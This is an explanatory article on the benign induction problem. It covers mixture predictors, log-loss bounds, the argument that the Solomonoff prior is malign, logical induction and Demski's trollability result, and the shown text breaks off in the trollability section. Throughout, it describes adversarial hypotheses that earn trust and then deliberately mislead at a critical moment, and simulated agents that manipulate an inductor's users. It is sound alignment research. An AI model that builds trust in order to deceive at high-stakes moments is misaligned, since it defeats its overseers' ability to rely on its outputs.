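# Benign induction: what logical induction solves and what it leaves open

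## What benign induction asks for

Benign induction is an open problem in AI alignment and the theory of learning. Induction here means predicting what comes next from what came before. A learner usually combines many candidate predictors and relies most on those with the best record. But some candidates may predict well only until the learner relies on them, then mislead it when an error would do the most damage. The problem is to build a learner whose predictions are safe to act on even if some of its candidates behave this way.

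The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this worry, and by 2017 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the mathematics of AI alignment, were calling it the benign induction problem. In 2016, some of them had published logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The theory is directly relevant to the problem because it limits misleading predictors by having them bet against one another.

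### Inductors, hypotheses and mixtures

An inductor is a procedure that takes past observations and outputs probabilities for what comes next. For example, it might take the daily weather in one place and output the probability of rain tomorrow. It combines candidate predictors, which are called its hypotheses. A hypothesis can be any rule that turns past observations into a probability, even a computer program that no one can understand.

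Before the first observation, each hypothesis has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. These starting weights are the prior. The inductor's prediction is a mixture, an average of what the hypotheses predict, weighted by their current weights.

Suppose two hypotheses about the weather each have weight one half. The chance of rain each day is 90 per cent under hypothesis A and 50 per cent under hypothesis B, so the mixture's forecast is 70 per cent. Then it rains. Bayesian updating multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The products are 0.45 and 0.25, so A now has a weight of about 0.64 and B about 0.36, and the mixture's forecast for the next day rises to 76 per cent. After a long run of wet days, A has nearly all the weight.

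The updating rule uses only the probabilities that each hypothesis assigned to past observations, so two hypotheses that have always assigned the same probabilities keep the same ratio of weights, however differently they work internally.

The most general mixture of this kind, due to Ray Solomonoff, uses every computer program as a hypothesis. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes its prior as the result of feeding coin flips, instead of a program, to a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Coin flips produce short programs more often than long ones. Each additional bit halves a program's weight, so a program of *n* bits has a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ. This weighting is called the universal prior. No machine can compute it exactly, but theorists use it as an ideal because a mixture built on it can learn to imitate any predictive algorithm.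 Because the mixture contains every program, it also contains programs that nobody would have chosen to include.

### What the mixture guarantees

Theorists compare predictors by their log loss, which is higher when the outcome was more surprising. If a predictor gave probability *p* to what happened, its log loss for that round is log(1/*p*), measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A probability of 1/2 for the true outcome gives a loss of one bit, a probability of 1/1,024 gives ten bits, and a probability of 1 gives zero.

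Mixtures come with a well-known guarantee in these terms, and the proof takes three lines. Write *h*(*x*) for the probability that a hypothesis *h* gives to the whole sequence of observations *x*. This is the product of its probabilities round by round, so its total log loss is log(1/*h*(*x*)). With Bayesian updating, the probability *M*(*x*) that the mixture gives to the same sequence is the sum, over all hypotheses, of prior weight times *h*(*x*). No term in that sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. For a hypothesis with prior weight *w*:

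*M*(*x*) ≥ *w* · *h*(*x*)

Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives the bound:

log(1/*M*(*x*)) ≤ log(1/*h*(*x*)) + log(1/*w*)

The mixture's total loss exceeds that of *h* by at most log(1/*w*), however long the sequence runs. Demski and Garrabrant explain this result as a way of allocating trust among experts. An expert's prior weight is the initial trust in it, and that trust grows whenever the expert does better than the mixture. By the time the mixture's loss exceeds the expert's by log(1/*w*), the mixture is copying that expert exactly. Under the universal prior, log(1/*w*) is the length of the program, so the total loss of a mixture over all programs never exceeds that of a 5,000-bit predictor by more than about 5,000 bits.

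This result is strong because it holds for every hypothesis at once and for every possible sequence of observations. It does not need realizability, the assumption that the hypothesis set contains the truth or something as good. But it bounds only the total loss and doesn't determine which rounds the loss falls on. Log loss also counts every round equally, whether or not anyone acts on the prediction.

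### Demski's statement of the problem

Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, described the problem in *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* (2017) and credited the underlying idea to Christiano. He imagined a mixture containing adversarial hypotheses that look like serious ones. They gain credibility by making good predictions much of the time, but then "at a critical juncture they make bad predictions which do you harm."

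An adversarial hypothesis predicts well to gain weight and mispredicts when this serves an aim other than accuracy. The treacherous turn is the moment when it stops predicting well and uses that weight. A rule for producing probabilities can have an aim in this sense if its program simulates agents who choose the output with a purpose, a possibility Mark Xu argues for in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Demski and Garrabrant treat this as one case of a wider hazard. Any search over a space rich enough to contain agents may find one, and an agent whose goals differ from the searcher's has a reason to appear to share the searcher's goals. Demski and Garrabrant also list induction among the restricted cases worth studying on their own.

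Demski's "critical juncture" requires a high-stakes question, meaning one where someone acts on the predicted answer and a single error does lasting harm. Jessica Taylor gives an example in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. People build an inductor, feed it a stream of bits from a sensor, and ask it to predict the next bits, which will come from a person in a sealed room who thinks for a year and then writes down the result. The users want the result now, so they act on the inductor's prediction. A year later the real bits arrive and the inductor updates on them. If the prediction was a message composed to manipulate its readers, the correction comes a year too late. Taylor remarks that this is probably not the best way to use an inductor, but people typically act on any prediction worth having before they find out whether it was right.

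Another reason Demski cared about benign induction was that he considered it part of what he called robust optimization, the study of systems that do not go far wrong when their designers get the goal slightly wrong. He wrote that if people could trust an inductor's output, they could ask it which optimization techniques are safe.

### Example: ten bits on round 1,001

An inductor has two hypotheses, an honest one with prior weight 1/1025 and an adversarial one with prior weight 1024/1025. A gap this large can easily arise, since under the universal prior a program ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times its weight.

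For 1,000 rounds the two hypotheses make identical, correct predictions. Each update multiplies both weights by the same number, so the weights are still 1/1025 and 1024/1025 at the end. The inductor's excellent record therefore gives no evidence about which hypothesis to rely on.

In round 1,001, the question is high-stakes and has two possible answers. The honest hypothesis gives the true answer probability 1, and the adversarial hypothesis gives it probability 0. The mixture therefore gives the true answer a probability of 1/1025, about 0.1 per cent, and anyone who relies on it confidently acts on the wrong answer.

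The mixture loses log₂(1025) bits on round 1,001, slightly more than ten, while the honest hypothesis loses nothing. Their losses were the same on every earlier round, so the mixture's total excess is log₂(1025) bits. This is exactly the most the guarantee allows, since the bound is log(1/*w*) and the honest hypothesis has weight *w* = 1/1025. From round 1,002 on, the adversarial hypothesis has zero weight and the mixture makes the same predictions as the honest one. Averaged over the 1,001 rounds, the excess is about a hundredth of a bit per round, which would pass for near-perfect performance on most evaluations.

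Realizability does not help here. The hypothesis set in the example contains the truth, with a weight that is small but far from negligible.

More data before the question would not help either. If the hypotheses agreed for a million rounds instead of the thousand, their weights on the critical round would not change. According to a comment under Taylor's post, attackers would presumably design the malicious hypothesis to diverge from the correct one only late, so a long period of passive observation is no defence.

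The error can also be spread over several questions. Suppose the adversarial hypothesis gives the true answer a probability of 10 per cent, rather than zero as before, on each of four high-stakes questions in a row, while the honest hypothesis still gives it 100 per cent.

| Round | Mixture's probability for the true answer | Loss in bits | Weight of the adversarial hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
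| 1,001 | 10.1% | 3.31 | 99.0% |
| 1,002 | 10.9% | 3.20 | 91.1% |
| 1,003 | 18.0% | 2.47 | 50.6% |
| 1,004 | 54.5% | 0.88 | 9.3% |

The mixture assigns more than 80 per cent probability to the wrong answer on each of three consecutive questions. After the first of these, the adversarial hypothesis still has 99 per cent of the weight. The losses over the four rounds total 9.9 bits, so the bound holds again.

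Commenters on a later post about the universal prior, *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, argued about this guarantee. One defended a version of Solomonoff's mixture restricted to programs of limited length and running time, on the grounds that its total expected error over all the data it will ever receive cannot exceed a fixed number of bits. Another replied that adversarial hypotheses also have very good average error and so "exist well below the bound", and that they can choose when to make false predictions. The second commenter offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post showing that error bounds rule out such hypotheses.

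The worked example supports the reply. The bound is correct, but it allows a confident error on any one question that the adversarial hypothesis singles out. Defenders of the bound can still argue that in ordinary use, where each error does little harm and the next observation corrects it, most users would accept a loss of ten bits, or even a few thousand, over a lifetime of predictions. The disagreement is about whether anyone will put high-stakes questions to the inductor.

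### What would count as a solution

Demski describes robustness as tolerance of error, and models it with an adversary that has limited power to cause trouble. A robust method has to do well against every adversary within that limit, whereas an ordinary Bayesian argument shows only that a method does well on average, according to the prior.

For induction, the requirement would be roughly that whenever a set of hypotheses includes a good one with reasonable weight, every prediction someone acts on should be close to that hypothesis's prediction. This should hold however bad the other hypotheses are, even if they act together. The log-loss bound already covers all such sets, but it doesn't guarantee that every prediction is close, because it limits a sum over rounds and the harm happens in a single round.

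An inductor that never answers is safe but useless, so a solution also has to limit how often the learner may decline to answer. The phrase "a reasonable weight" matters because a method that protects the good hypothesis against rivals of similar weight may achieve nothing if that hypothesis begins with a weight of one in 10³⁰⁰. The commenter under Taylor's post who expected attackers to make their hypothesis diverge late similarly divides the task into bringing the probability of the correct hypothesis into the same range as that of the malicious ones, and dealing correctly with the uncertainty that remains when both have appreciable weight. Work on the first part changes the prior, and work on the second changes the rule by which the learner turns weighted hypotheses into an output. Demski's partial answer addresses the second part with a rule that the learner gives no prediction unless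 its leading hypotheses nearly agree.

Neither part involves certifying a particular hypothesis as trustworthy. The sets of hypotheses are enormous, and in Solomonoff's case infinite, so nobody can check them one at a time. Many of the programs in them would also mean nothing to a human reader. A record of past predictions cannot show which hypothesis is trustworthy, because an honest hypothesis and an adversarial one may have the same record until the adversarial one turns. Anyone who could identify the honest hypothesis in advance could predict with it alone and would not need a mixture. Safety therefore has to come from how the learner combines hypotheses when some of them are bad and have not been identified.

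### How the problem differs from its neighbours

The mixture also loses bits to a hypothesis that is merely wrong, but that hypothesis's errors are unrelated to the stakes. If the adversarial hypothesis in the example were replaced by an otherwise sound forecasting program that fails on one randomly chosen round, the mixture would lose the same ten bits. If one question in a thousand is high-stakes, the failure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling on such a question. An adversarial hypothesis errs on the high-stakes question every time, yet the log loss is the same. Testing with more questions will eventually expose the faulty program, but it will expose the adversarial one only if some of the questions are high-stakes or the adversarial hypothesis cannot tell a test question from a real one.

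Overfitting happens when a model fits the accidents of its training data and so does worse on new data from the same source. Practitioners detect it by testing the model on data held back from training. An adversarial hypothesis passes this test because it predicts correctly everywhere except at the turn. Demski still saw the two problems as related. He regarded overfitting as a special case of a more general failure, in which optimizing hard for a slightly wrong target gives much worse than slightly wrong results, and he hoped this connection would make work on robustness easier for machine-learning practitioners to absorb.

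When data is corrupted, by tampering or a failed sensor, a good hypothesis may lose weight because the observations are wrong. In the example above, every observation is true, so a method that cleaned the data would find nothing to remove, and the adversarial hypothesis would still have all its weight at round 1,001. The mathematics of the two problems may still overlap, since both assume an adversary with limited power. A commenter under Demski's post suggested that research on learning from untrusted data was relevant, and was told that it looked relevant at first glance.

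The oldest related problem is David Hume's problem of induction, the question of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. The philosopher of science John Norton gives the stock examples from the sceptical tradition: past sunrises support future sunrises, and bread that has nourished supports the claim that bread always will. Hume's doubt applies to every inference from past to future, even in a world with no adversaries. Benign induction sets that doubt aside and assumes that some hypothesis in the set will keep predicting well. The remaining problem is how to benefit from that hypothesis without being vulnerable to the others.

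Nelson Goodman's twentieth-century variant comes closer. All the emeralds examined so far are green, but they are also "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. The two descriptions fit the same evidence but make different predictions from that date on, just as the two hypotheses do on round 1,001. The usual reply is that "grue" is the more complicated description and deserves less weight. That reply works for benign induction only if adversarial hypotheses are always more complicated than honest ones, which the people who worry about the problem dispute. Goodman's date is also arbitrary, whereas a treacherous turn comes when it will do the most harm.

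### Garrabrant's comment on logical induction

In the same post, Demski presented logical induction as essentially a robustness result. A logical inductor is a sequence of probabilities for mathematical statements that works like a list of market prices. A trader is an efficiently computable strategy for buying and selling at those prices. By definition, no trader can gain without limit against a logical inductor while its possible losses stay bounded. This is a "for all" requirement, since it covers every trader. Demski compared it with the classical Dutch book argument, which says that anyone whose probabilities break the rules of probability theory will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

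Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction, thought the comparison undersold the theory. He commented on the post that a Dutch book argument shows only that an incoherent reasoner could lose money, whereas logical inductors get good behaviour by stopping adversaries inside the reasoning process from making "a specific kind of treacherous turn". He saw most of the theory as a general framework for robust learning that has little to do with logic. The framework pools experts so that they monitor one another and bet against adversarial experts that try to turn. In his view, logic was a demanding application because it is rich enough to contain adversaries, and the usual methods of induction let them manipulate the reasoner.

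Garrabrant said that logical induction "still does not solve benign induction," although this description makes it sound like the kind of combining rule that benign induction needs. He allowed that it was perhaps only slightly more robust than other approaches.

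## The argument that a universal prior contains adversarial hypotheses

The adversarial hypothesis in the worked example had the weight of a program ten bits shorter than the honest one. Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that a program that deceives may well be shorter than one that just predicts, at least for the data that people feed to an inductor when a lot depends on the answer. Mark Xu restated the argument in 2020 in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. "Malign" is now the usual word for a prior that gives adversarial hypotheses a large share of the weight.

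The argument has five steps:

1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes.
2. In some of these universes, agents with preferences evolve and spread.
3. The agents work out that people in other universes use the universal prior for important decisions, and they want to influence those decisions.
4. They gain control of whatever part of their universe the program prints as its output.
5. Their program has more weight than the honest description of the data, so the mixture follows them when they turn.

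Xu illustrates the idea with a joke programming language that requires programmers to type every letter outside quotation marks ten times. The shortest way to write most programs in this language is to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and call the command that runs quoted text as code. If the joke language had safety features that Python lacks, programs written this way would bypass them. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts a stream of data may do so indirectly, by simulating another universe with its own inhabitants.

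### Small universes with agents in them

Xu's example of a small universe is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have produced versions of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes in different languages, and one of them told Xu that the 6-byte version holds closer to 4 bytes of information. Xu allows another 8 bytes for a starting pattern on an eight-by-eight grid and 2 for an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals. He rounds the total to about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range for a universe that produces agents. Christiano's guess is lower, as he expects that Turing machines with two to four internal states can generate physics rich enough for life.

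The size of the starting pattern is the least well supported of these figures. A pattern of 10 cells can grow forever in the Game of Life, and a pattern of 12 cells can copy itself in a closely related game, but neither is anything like an ecosystem. Xu thinks eight bytes would be enough, though he says he is no expert. If the pattern had to be a hundred times larger, the program would still be under 1,000 bytes.

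The universal prior weights a program only by its length, so the universe can also run for as long as it takes to produce agents. A program that runs for a trillion simulated years is hardly longer than one that runs for a second, provided the number of years is easy to write down. Xu thinks it likely that natural selection, which is a simple regularity, will produce agents in many universes given that much time, and that these agents will expand because more resources make almost any goal easier to achieve.

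### Whether the agents would try, and what they could know

Agents who discover that their own physics is simple can infer that a short program generates their universe. Their behaviour is then part of the universal prior. If someone elsewhere uses that prior to make a decision, the agents can influence the decision by influencing the prediction. Xu's deliberately contrived example is the question "what program should be written and executed next?" The agents would want the answer to be a program that shares their values, or even one that recreates them in the questioner's world.

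A civilisation does not have to be likely to attempt this. If the probability that it does is one in a thousand, the hypothesis in which it makes the attempt is only ten bits longer. If the probability is one in a hundred, the hypothesis is about seven bits longer.

One objection is that simulating other universes takes a lot of computing power, which the agents could use for something they value more. Xu replies that the amount needed is roughly fixed while the agents might influence many universes, and that some universes will have far more computing power than others.

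A more serious difficulty is that nobody can compute the universal prior. Agents in a computable universe therefore cannot simulate anyone using it, and at best they can study people who use a computable approximation. People who build a predictor for practical use want answers quickly, so their approximation would favour fast programs. A program that has to simulate galaxies before it predicts anything is extremely slow. The agents would therefore influence only the ideal prior, which nobody uses, and not the approximations they can understand.

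Self-reference also poses a problem. If the agents simulate a universe in which an inductor runs their own program, the simulation contains a slower copy of itself, which contains an even slower one. By the time the agents' simulation reaches the point at which the inductor reads their output, the actual inductor may have read it long ago.

Defenders reply that manipulating a process requires much less than fully simulating it. An expert competing with others to advise a government can guess which signals the officials trust and where the other experts are weak without simulating the government. Agents could likewise estimate how civilisations generally use inductors. Sceptics answer that small approximations can have large effects. Air behaves almost as if it had no friction, but a theory that ignores friction misses the thin layer of air around a wing and gets the forces on the wing badly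 wrong. Similarly, an approximate prior might behave very differently from the ideal one if it contains agents who rely on a cruder approximation, which contains agents who rely on a still cruder one, and so on.

This seems to be the strongest objection to the argument as Christiano originally framed it, because it casts doubt on whether anyone could be in the situation he describes. The objection is weaker when the argument is applied to a computable inductor that searches through many programs, because nothing uncomputable is involved and some of those programs may reason more efficiently than the inductor does.

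Some people would rather remove the agents' motive. If an inductor's user resolved never to do what hypothetical simulators want, the simulators would gain nothing by trying to influence the user. A commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* made this point, and another replied that a decision-maker has to get its picture of the situation from somewhere. If it gets that picture from the inductor, the agents' influence looks like an ordinary belief about the world rather than an attack. Xu considers a collective version, in which every civilisation realises that the prior is malign and refuses to use it, so that nobody has anything to influence. That equilibrium fails if even a few civilisations miss the danger or cannot coordinate.

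### Whether the agents can reach the output

A program that simulates a universe must also specify which part of that universe to print, which Xu calls the output channel. One of his examples is a program that simulates our universe and, from 2100, prints 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. Anyone who can move the iron controls that program's predictions. The program is too long to have much weight in the prior, but agents who understand their own physics could rank the possible channels by length and concentrate on the shortest ones they can influence.

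Agents may be unable to influence the channels with the shortest descriptions. In the Game of Life, the simplest instruction might be to read one particular cell from the first moment, long before any agents exist. Xu relays Christiano's answer that honest programs have the same problem. A program that predicts a camera must also specify where the camera is and when to start reading, so it can't use the simplest instruction either. A late starting time also adds little to a program's length, since some enormous numbers have very short descriptions.

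A critic of Christiano's post made the more basic objection that the agents have no evidence about the output channel. In the formal model, the program writes its output on a tape that the simulated world never reads, so nothing the agents observe depends on what the tape contains. For every machine that writes a 1 in given circumstances, there is an equally short machine that writes a 0. The critic's example is a small machine with 80 output instructions, each of which might write 0, write 1 or do nothing. The agents then face 3⁸⁰ equally likely possibilities, and intelligence does not help them choose.

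Christiano accepted that the agents cannot know the channel, but denied that they need to. An output rule only has to be more likely to read their signals than the data from a camera that was built without regard for the underlying program. The agents could encode their message in the highest-energy events in their universe, in clumps of matter the size of stars, and in a quadrillion cameras, all at once. Any output rule that happened to read one of these signals would print what they wanted. By comparison, a rule is unlikely to happen to read the magnetised spots on one hard drive on one planet. The critic later lowered his estimate of the agents' penalty for this step from 40 bits to 25, but kept the objection.

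### The anthropic update in bits

The argument now depends on how long the agents' program is compared with the honest one. Xu considers predicting what a certain person will type next. One program simulates the person and the room, another the whole Earth, and a third the whole universe from its beginning. The third may well be shorter than the second, because the universe probably had a simpler start than the Earth. But each program also needs instructions for locating the typist, which are likely to be complicated. A fourth program simulates a different universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate the typist.

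The honest program has length *L*. It contains the laws of physics, the starting conditions and directions to one particular source of data. The agents care only about the streams that people feed to an inductor before an important decision, so it doesn't matter to them if they predict other data badly.

Let *q* be the share of the universal prior that falls on these important streams. Restricting a probability distribution to a set with total probability *q* multiplies the probability of everything in the set by 1/*q*. An important stream that costs *L* bits under the full prior therefore costs only *L* − log₂(1/*q*) under the restricted one. The agents' program has to pay for their universe, their output channel and their decision to try. Call that cost *A*. The two lengths are:

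Honest: *L*

Adversarial: *L* − log₂(1/*q*) + *A*

*L* cancels when one compares them, so the adversarial hypothesis starts with more weight whenever *A* is smaller than log₂(1/*q*).

This saving is the anthropic update. In philosophy, anthropic reasoning draws conclusions from the fact that one is able to observe anything. Here, the agents reason from the fact that someone is consulting an inductor about the data. The Solomonoff prior, by contrast, gives no special status to data from a decision-maker's sensor, so the honest program must fully specify the sensor's location.

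If one part in a quadrillion of the prior falls on streams worth influencing, the saving is about 50 bits. Christiano thought it plausible that the agents' share of the prior is more than one in a million or one in a billion, which puts *A* at 20 to 30 bits. With these figures, the adversarial hypothesis is 20 to 30 bits shorter than the honest one and has a million to a billion times its weight.

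Xu's figures are harder to add up. He guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours the agents' own universe, which saves them 20 to 30 bits. He also supposes that one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence, which saves another ten. Together these fall well short of the 128 bits he allows for a universe based on the Game of Life. The rest would have to come from most data never reaching an inductor. Xu thinks the information in all these conditions comes to at least a megabyte, or eight million bits, though he admits to "some cart-horse issues". That seems too generous. The saving can never exceed *L*, because *q* is at least as large as the share of the prior that falls on the stream. A megabyte of saving would therefore require an honest program at least a megabyte long, and nobody knows whether the shortest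 one is anywhere near that.

### An honest program that makes the same update

The critic who raised the problem of the output tape also pointed out that a program does not need agents to make the anthropic update. It could contain a direct instruction to predict as the universal prior does but consider only streams on which someone bases an important decision. If that instruction takes *D* bits, the program's length is *L* − log₂(1/*q*) + *D*. This program gets the same saving as the agents, but contains no one who might turn adversarial. To dominate the mixture, the agents must therefore also outweigh this program, which requires *A* to be smaller than *D*.

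The critic estimated both costs:

| What the program must specify | Plausible range in bits | Best guess in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 10–50 | 18 |
| The program has not yet produced any output when they do | 10–30 | 18 |
| They guess correctly how to control the output | 18–150 | 40 |
| They decide to predict the important streams | 8–35 | 15 |
| They decide on a treacherous turn | 1–12 | 5 |
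| **Total for the agents (*A*)** | | **96** |
| **Direct instruction (*D*)** | 18–100 | **30** |

On the best guesses, the agents' program is 66 bits longer than the direct one. The later figure of 25 bits for controlling the output reduces the gap to 51 bits, which still gives the direct program about two quadrillion times as much weight.

Christiano thought this comparison had the description lengths reversed. A program that states the instruction directly must contain a description of the universal prior, and he thought even a simple interpreter for a language takes more code in that language than the simplest universes do. He also argued that if one program can search through many worlds for important decisions, another can search for signals that agents have built to attract such a search. He found it hard to imagine that the first kind of search would be easier to specify. The critic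 thought the two were probably within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

Nobody in the exchange derived any of these numbers, and the ranges are wide enough for either side to be right. But the exchange did narrow the question to whether "whatever evolved agents would choose to predict" has a shorter description than "whatever is important to predict". The length of the honest program and the number of important decisions no longer matter.

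A weaker version of the argument avoids this contest. It claims only that for some strings, the shortest program simulates a reasoner who chooses to output that string. This is easy to believe, since when a string's natural description is very long, a program that specifies a reasoner and its goals could be shorter. But the claim does not imply that the data from any particular camera is such a string.

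### A comparison with shared physics

Cole Wyeth reached a similar comparison with a different argument in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (April 2025). He calls the universe that uses the inductor Predictoria and the one that tries to influence it Adversaria. Wei Dai, responding to an earlier rebuttal by Wyeth, had assumed that both universes have the same laws of physics and that Adversaria runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria. The program for the real Predictoria then consists of the laws, Predictoria's starting conditions and a pointer to the right planet. The program for a simulated one consists of the same laws, Adversaria's starting conditions and a pointer to the simulation. The simulators' technology and plans add nothing to the program's length, because they result from running the physics forward.

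The trillion simulations do not multiply the weight by a trillion, since it takes about 40 extra bits to single out one simulation among a trillion. According to Wyeth, the comparison depends on whether Adversaria's laws take more bits to describe than a pointer to the inductor's place in Predictoria. He originally rejected the argument because Adversaria's program also needs a pointer to that place. He changed his mind because Adversaria would simulate only places with decision-makers in them, so its program already contains most of the information in the pointer. He does not claim to know which description is longer, but he argues that the pointer cannot be much longer than the laws, so Adversaria has at most a small advantage. His reason is that Adversaria's laws fill its universe with intelligent life, so intelligence must take few bits to describe once those laws are given, and a short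 description of intelligence makes the inductor easy to point to.

### Whether the agents could carry out the turn

Xu argues that a program can make a treacherous turn without containing an instruction to switch. The program contains only the laws and starting conditions of a universe, and the universe's inhabitants work out the plan to predict well and turn later. Xu is replying to the objection that a program that predicts correctly for a thousand rounds and then switches must be longer than an honest predictor, because it needs everything the honest predictor needs plus the instruction to switch. The usual reply to Goodman's "grue", that it needs an explicit date, does not settle the matter for the same reason, since agents can choose the date themselves.

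The inhabitants might also refuse to make deliberate errors. The line-by-line critic suggested that people who believe their world exists only while its output is correct would regard such an error as suicide, and that 999 in every 1,000 would vote against it. Christiano answered that nobody has to be running their world. The inductor he had in mind reasons abstractly about what such programs would output, so an error would not shut anything down.

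Civilisations with opposing aims might also cancel out each other's influence. Xu thinks this is unlikely for any one decision, because a hypothesis's weight falls exponentially with its length, so a single simple universe may have most of the influence. A hundred equally simple universes could still share that influence if each acted with a probability of 1 per cent.

A review of Xu's post raised the most optimistic objection, that enough data removes the danger. In any computable world, Solomonoff's mixture eventually predicts as well as the best program, so agents who keep deviating from the best predictions lose all their weight. The reviewer concluded that the problem can arise only where this guarantee fails, for instance because the world responds to the inductor's outputs. The reply, much like the one to the log-loss bound, was that agents can predict perfectly and defect only on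 decisions where no correction arrives in time. Training on similar questions with known answers would help only if the users can find those questions before the agents exploit one.

Wyeth makes a subtler argument from data. Agents need a moment at which to intervene, and specifying that moment adds little to a program's length only if the moment has a short description. Fewer than 2ᵏ moments have descriptions shorter than *k* bits, so such moments become rarer over time. If no intervention occurs, an inductor should gradually conclude that none is coming. Wyeth concedes that this could take many years, and that the possibility of intervention might still affect predictions around important moments. Wei Dai had also suggested that simulators could keep their weight from declining by abandoning each simulation some time after its intervention and starting a new one from the untouched history.

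### How much depends on Solomonoff's prior

No one will ever run Solomonoff induction, and Xu says its malignity might therefore not matter in the real world. Others think Solomonoff induction is only a convenient setting for a more general problem. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, writes that the part about Solomonoff induction is "not particularly load-bearing" and that a more general argument can replace it.

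Vanessa Kosoy, in a review published under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, identifies three conditions that the argument depends on. The reasoner favours simple explanations, it can work out what kinds of civilisation exist across possible universes, and its hypotheses are directly about its own observations. She calls the last condition Cartesianism. A Cartesian reasoner has to explain why it sees the world from its particular point of view. A physical theory needs many extra bits to specify a rule connecting the world to that viewpoint. The hypothesis that simulators are deliberately focusing on the reasoner's viewpoint needs fewer. Kosoy expects any sufficiently powerful Cartesian AI to be vulnerable, including one built on neural networks.

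A commenter objected that this is not how people reason, and that he could hardly imagine being more than 95 per cent confident in any argument about simulators. Kosoy answered that his doubt may only reflect how little anyone knows about the subject, and that confidence would be reasonable if the simulation hypothesis explained the exact values of physical constants and nothing else did.

Her answer raises the question of whether following the simulators would be a mistake. Wyeth used to think it would not be, because if the universal prior is a sound guide to what is likely, and it gives high probability to being in a simulation, its users ought to take that possibility seriously. Sam Eisenstat and others persuaded him that the prior does make a mistake here. People know that whatever makes predictions about their universe is part of that universe. Solomonoff's mixture does not assume this,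 so it treats being attached to a robot's sensors as surprising, which adds weight to the simulators. Wyeth compares this to arguing that a thinking being is so unlikely that another thinking being must have created it on purpose.

He still has many reservations. The argument requires Adversaria to be simple and to evolve intelligent life fairly early, because a pointer to a very late time might be long. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes, have enormous computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rivals they cannot fully predict. Predictoria must also be able to reason about them. He sees no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but he guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'."

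### Which steps are in dispute, and whether benign induction needs them

Few participants dispute that short programs can simulate universes with agents in them, or that the universal prior gives such programs some weight. They disagree about what the agents could know about an uncomputable prior and about their own output channel. They disagree most about how much weight the programs get, with estimates that differ by scores of bits. Jessica Taylor opens *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* by stating without qualification that the universal prior is malign, then discusses possible remedies. The more recent discussion does not support that much confidence. Abram Demski's index page *Malign Prior Arguments*, last updated in February 2026, lists some posts that defend the argument and others that doubt it.

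Showing that adversarial hypotheses exist takes much less than Christiano's argument. Any hypothesis set that contains all short programs also contains crude deceivers, such as a copy of the honest predictor with an added instruction to give the wrong answer on round 1,001. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the deceiver has about a millionth of the honest predictor's weight and shifts the mixture's answer on that round by about one part in a million. A rich hypothesis set therefore guarantees that adversarial hypotheses exist, but not that they do harm.

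Adversarial hypotheses do harm when they have about as much weight as the best honest hypothesis, or more. Christiano's argument is one reason to expect them to have that much weight. This could also happen in an inductor with limited computing power, if the honest program is too slow to include and the best remaining predictor is an agent with its own aims. That case would not require simulated civilisations or an uncomputable prior.

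The dispute over weight affects how strong a solution has to be. The critic estimates that the honest program starts with far more weight than the agents, while Christiano estimates that it may start with a billionth of theirs.

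## How a choice of true proofs can manipulate a reasoner

The adversaries described so far are hypotheses inside the learner, but someone outside it can also do damage by choosing what it sees. Someone who shows a mathematical reasoner only correct proofs can make it believe or doubt an open conjecture almost at will. Abram Demski proved this in 2016 for a natural way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

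### Probabilities for unproved sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why someone might know exactly which program a computer is running but not what it will output. The input may depend on a coin toss that the person did not see, in which case only looking at the coin will help. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, and the person has not had time to work it out. The second case is an example of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. More thinking can remove it without any new observation.

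Mathematicians deal with logical uncertainty all the time. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, many people became more confident in the twin prime conjecture, although his proof did not settle it. It also seems reasonable to assign a probability of one half to the claim that a particular, very distant digit of π is odd, even though arithmetic already determines the answer.

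Standard probability theory doesn't allow this. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Every statement implies every true mathematical statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and the reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Only a reasoner who already knows all of logic can obey the rule. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the difficulty in 1950, and the philosopher Ian Hacking was among those who later proposed applying the rule only after someone has proved the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this leaves open which probabilities to use before there is a proof. In MIRI's *New report* (2015), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote that no satisfactory theory yet existed.

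An obvious approach is to start with a computable prior and update it by Bayes' rule whenever a proof arrives. Demski's result in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* applies to this approach. He calls the person who chooses the proofs a troll.

### One cycle of manipulation

A reasoner gives sentences A and B a probability of 1/2 each and treats them as independent. The troll then shows it a proof that A implies B.

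| Case | Before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A true, B true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A true, B false | 1/4 | 0 |
| A false, B true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A false, B false | 1/4 | 1/3 |

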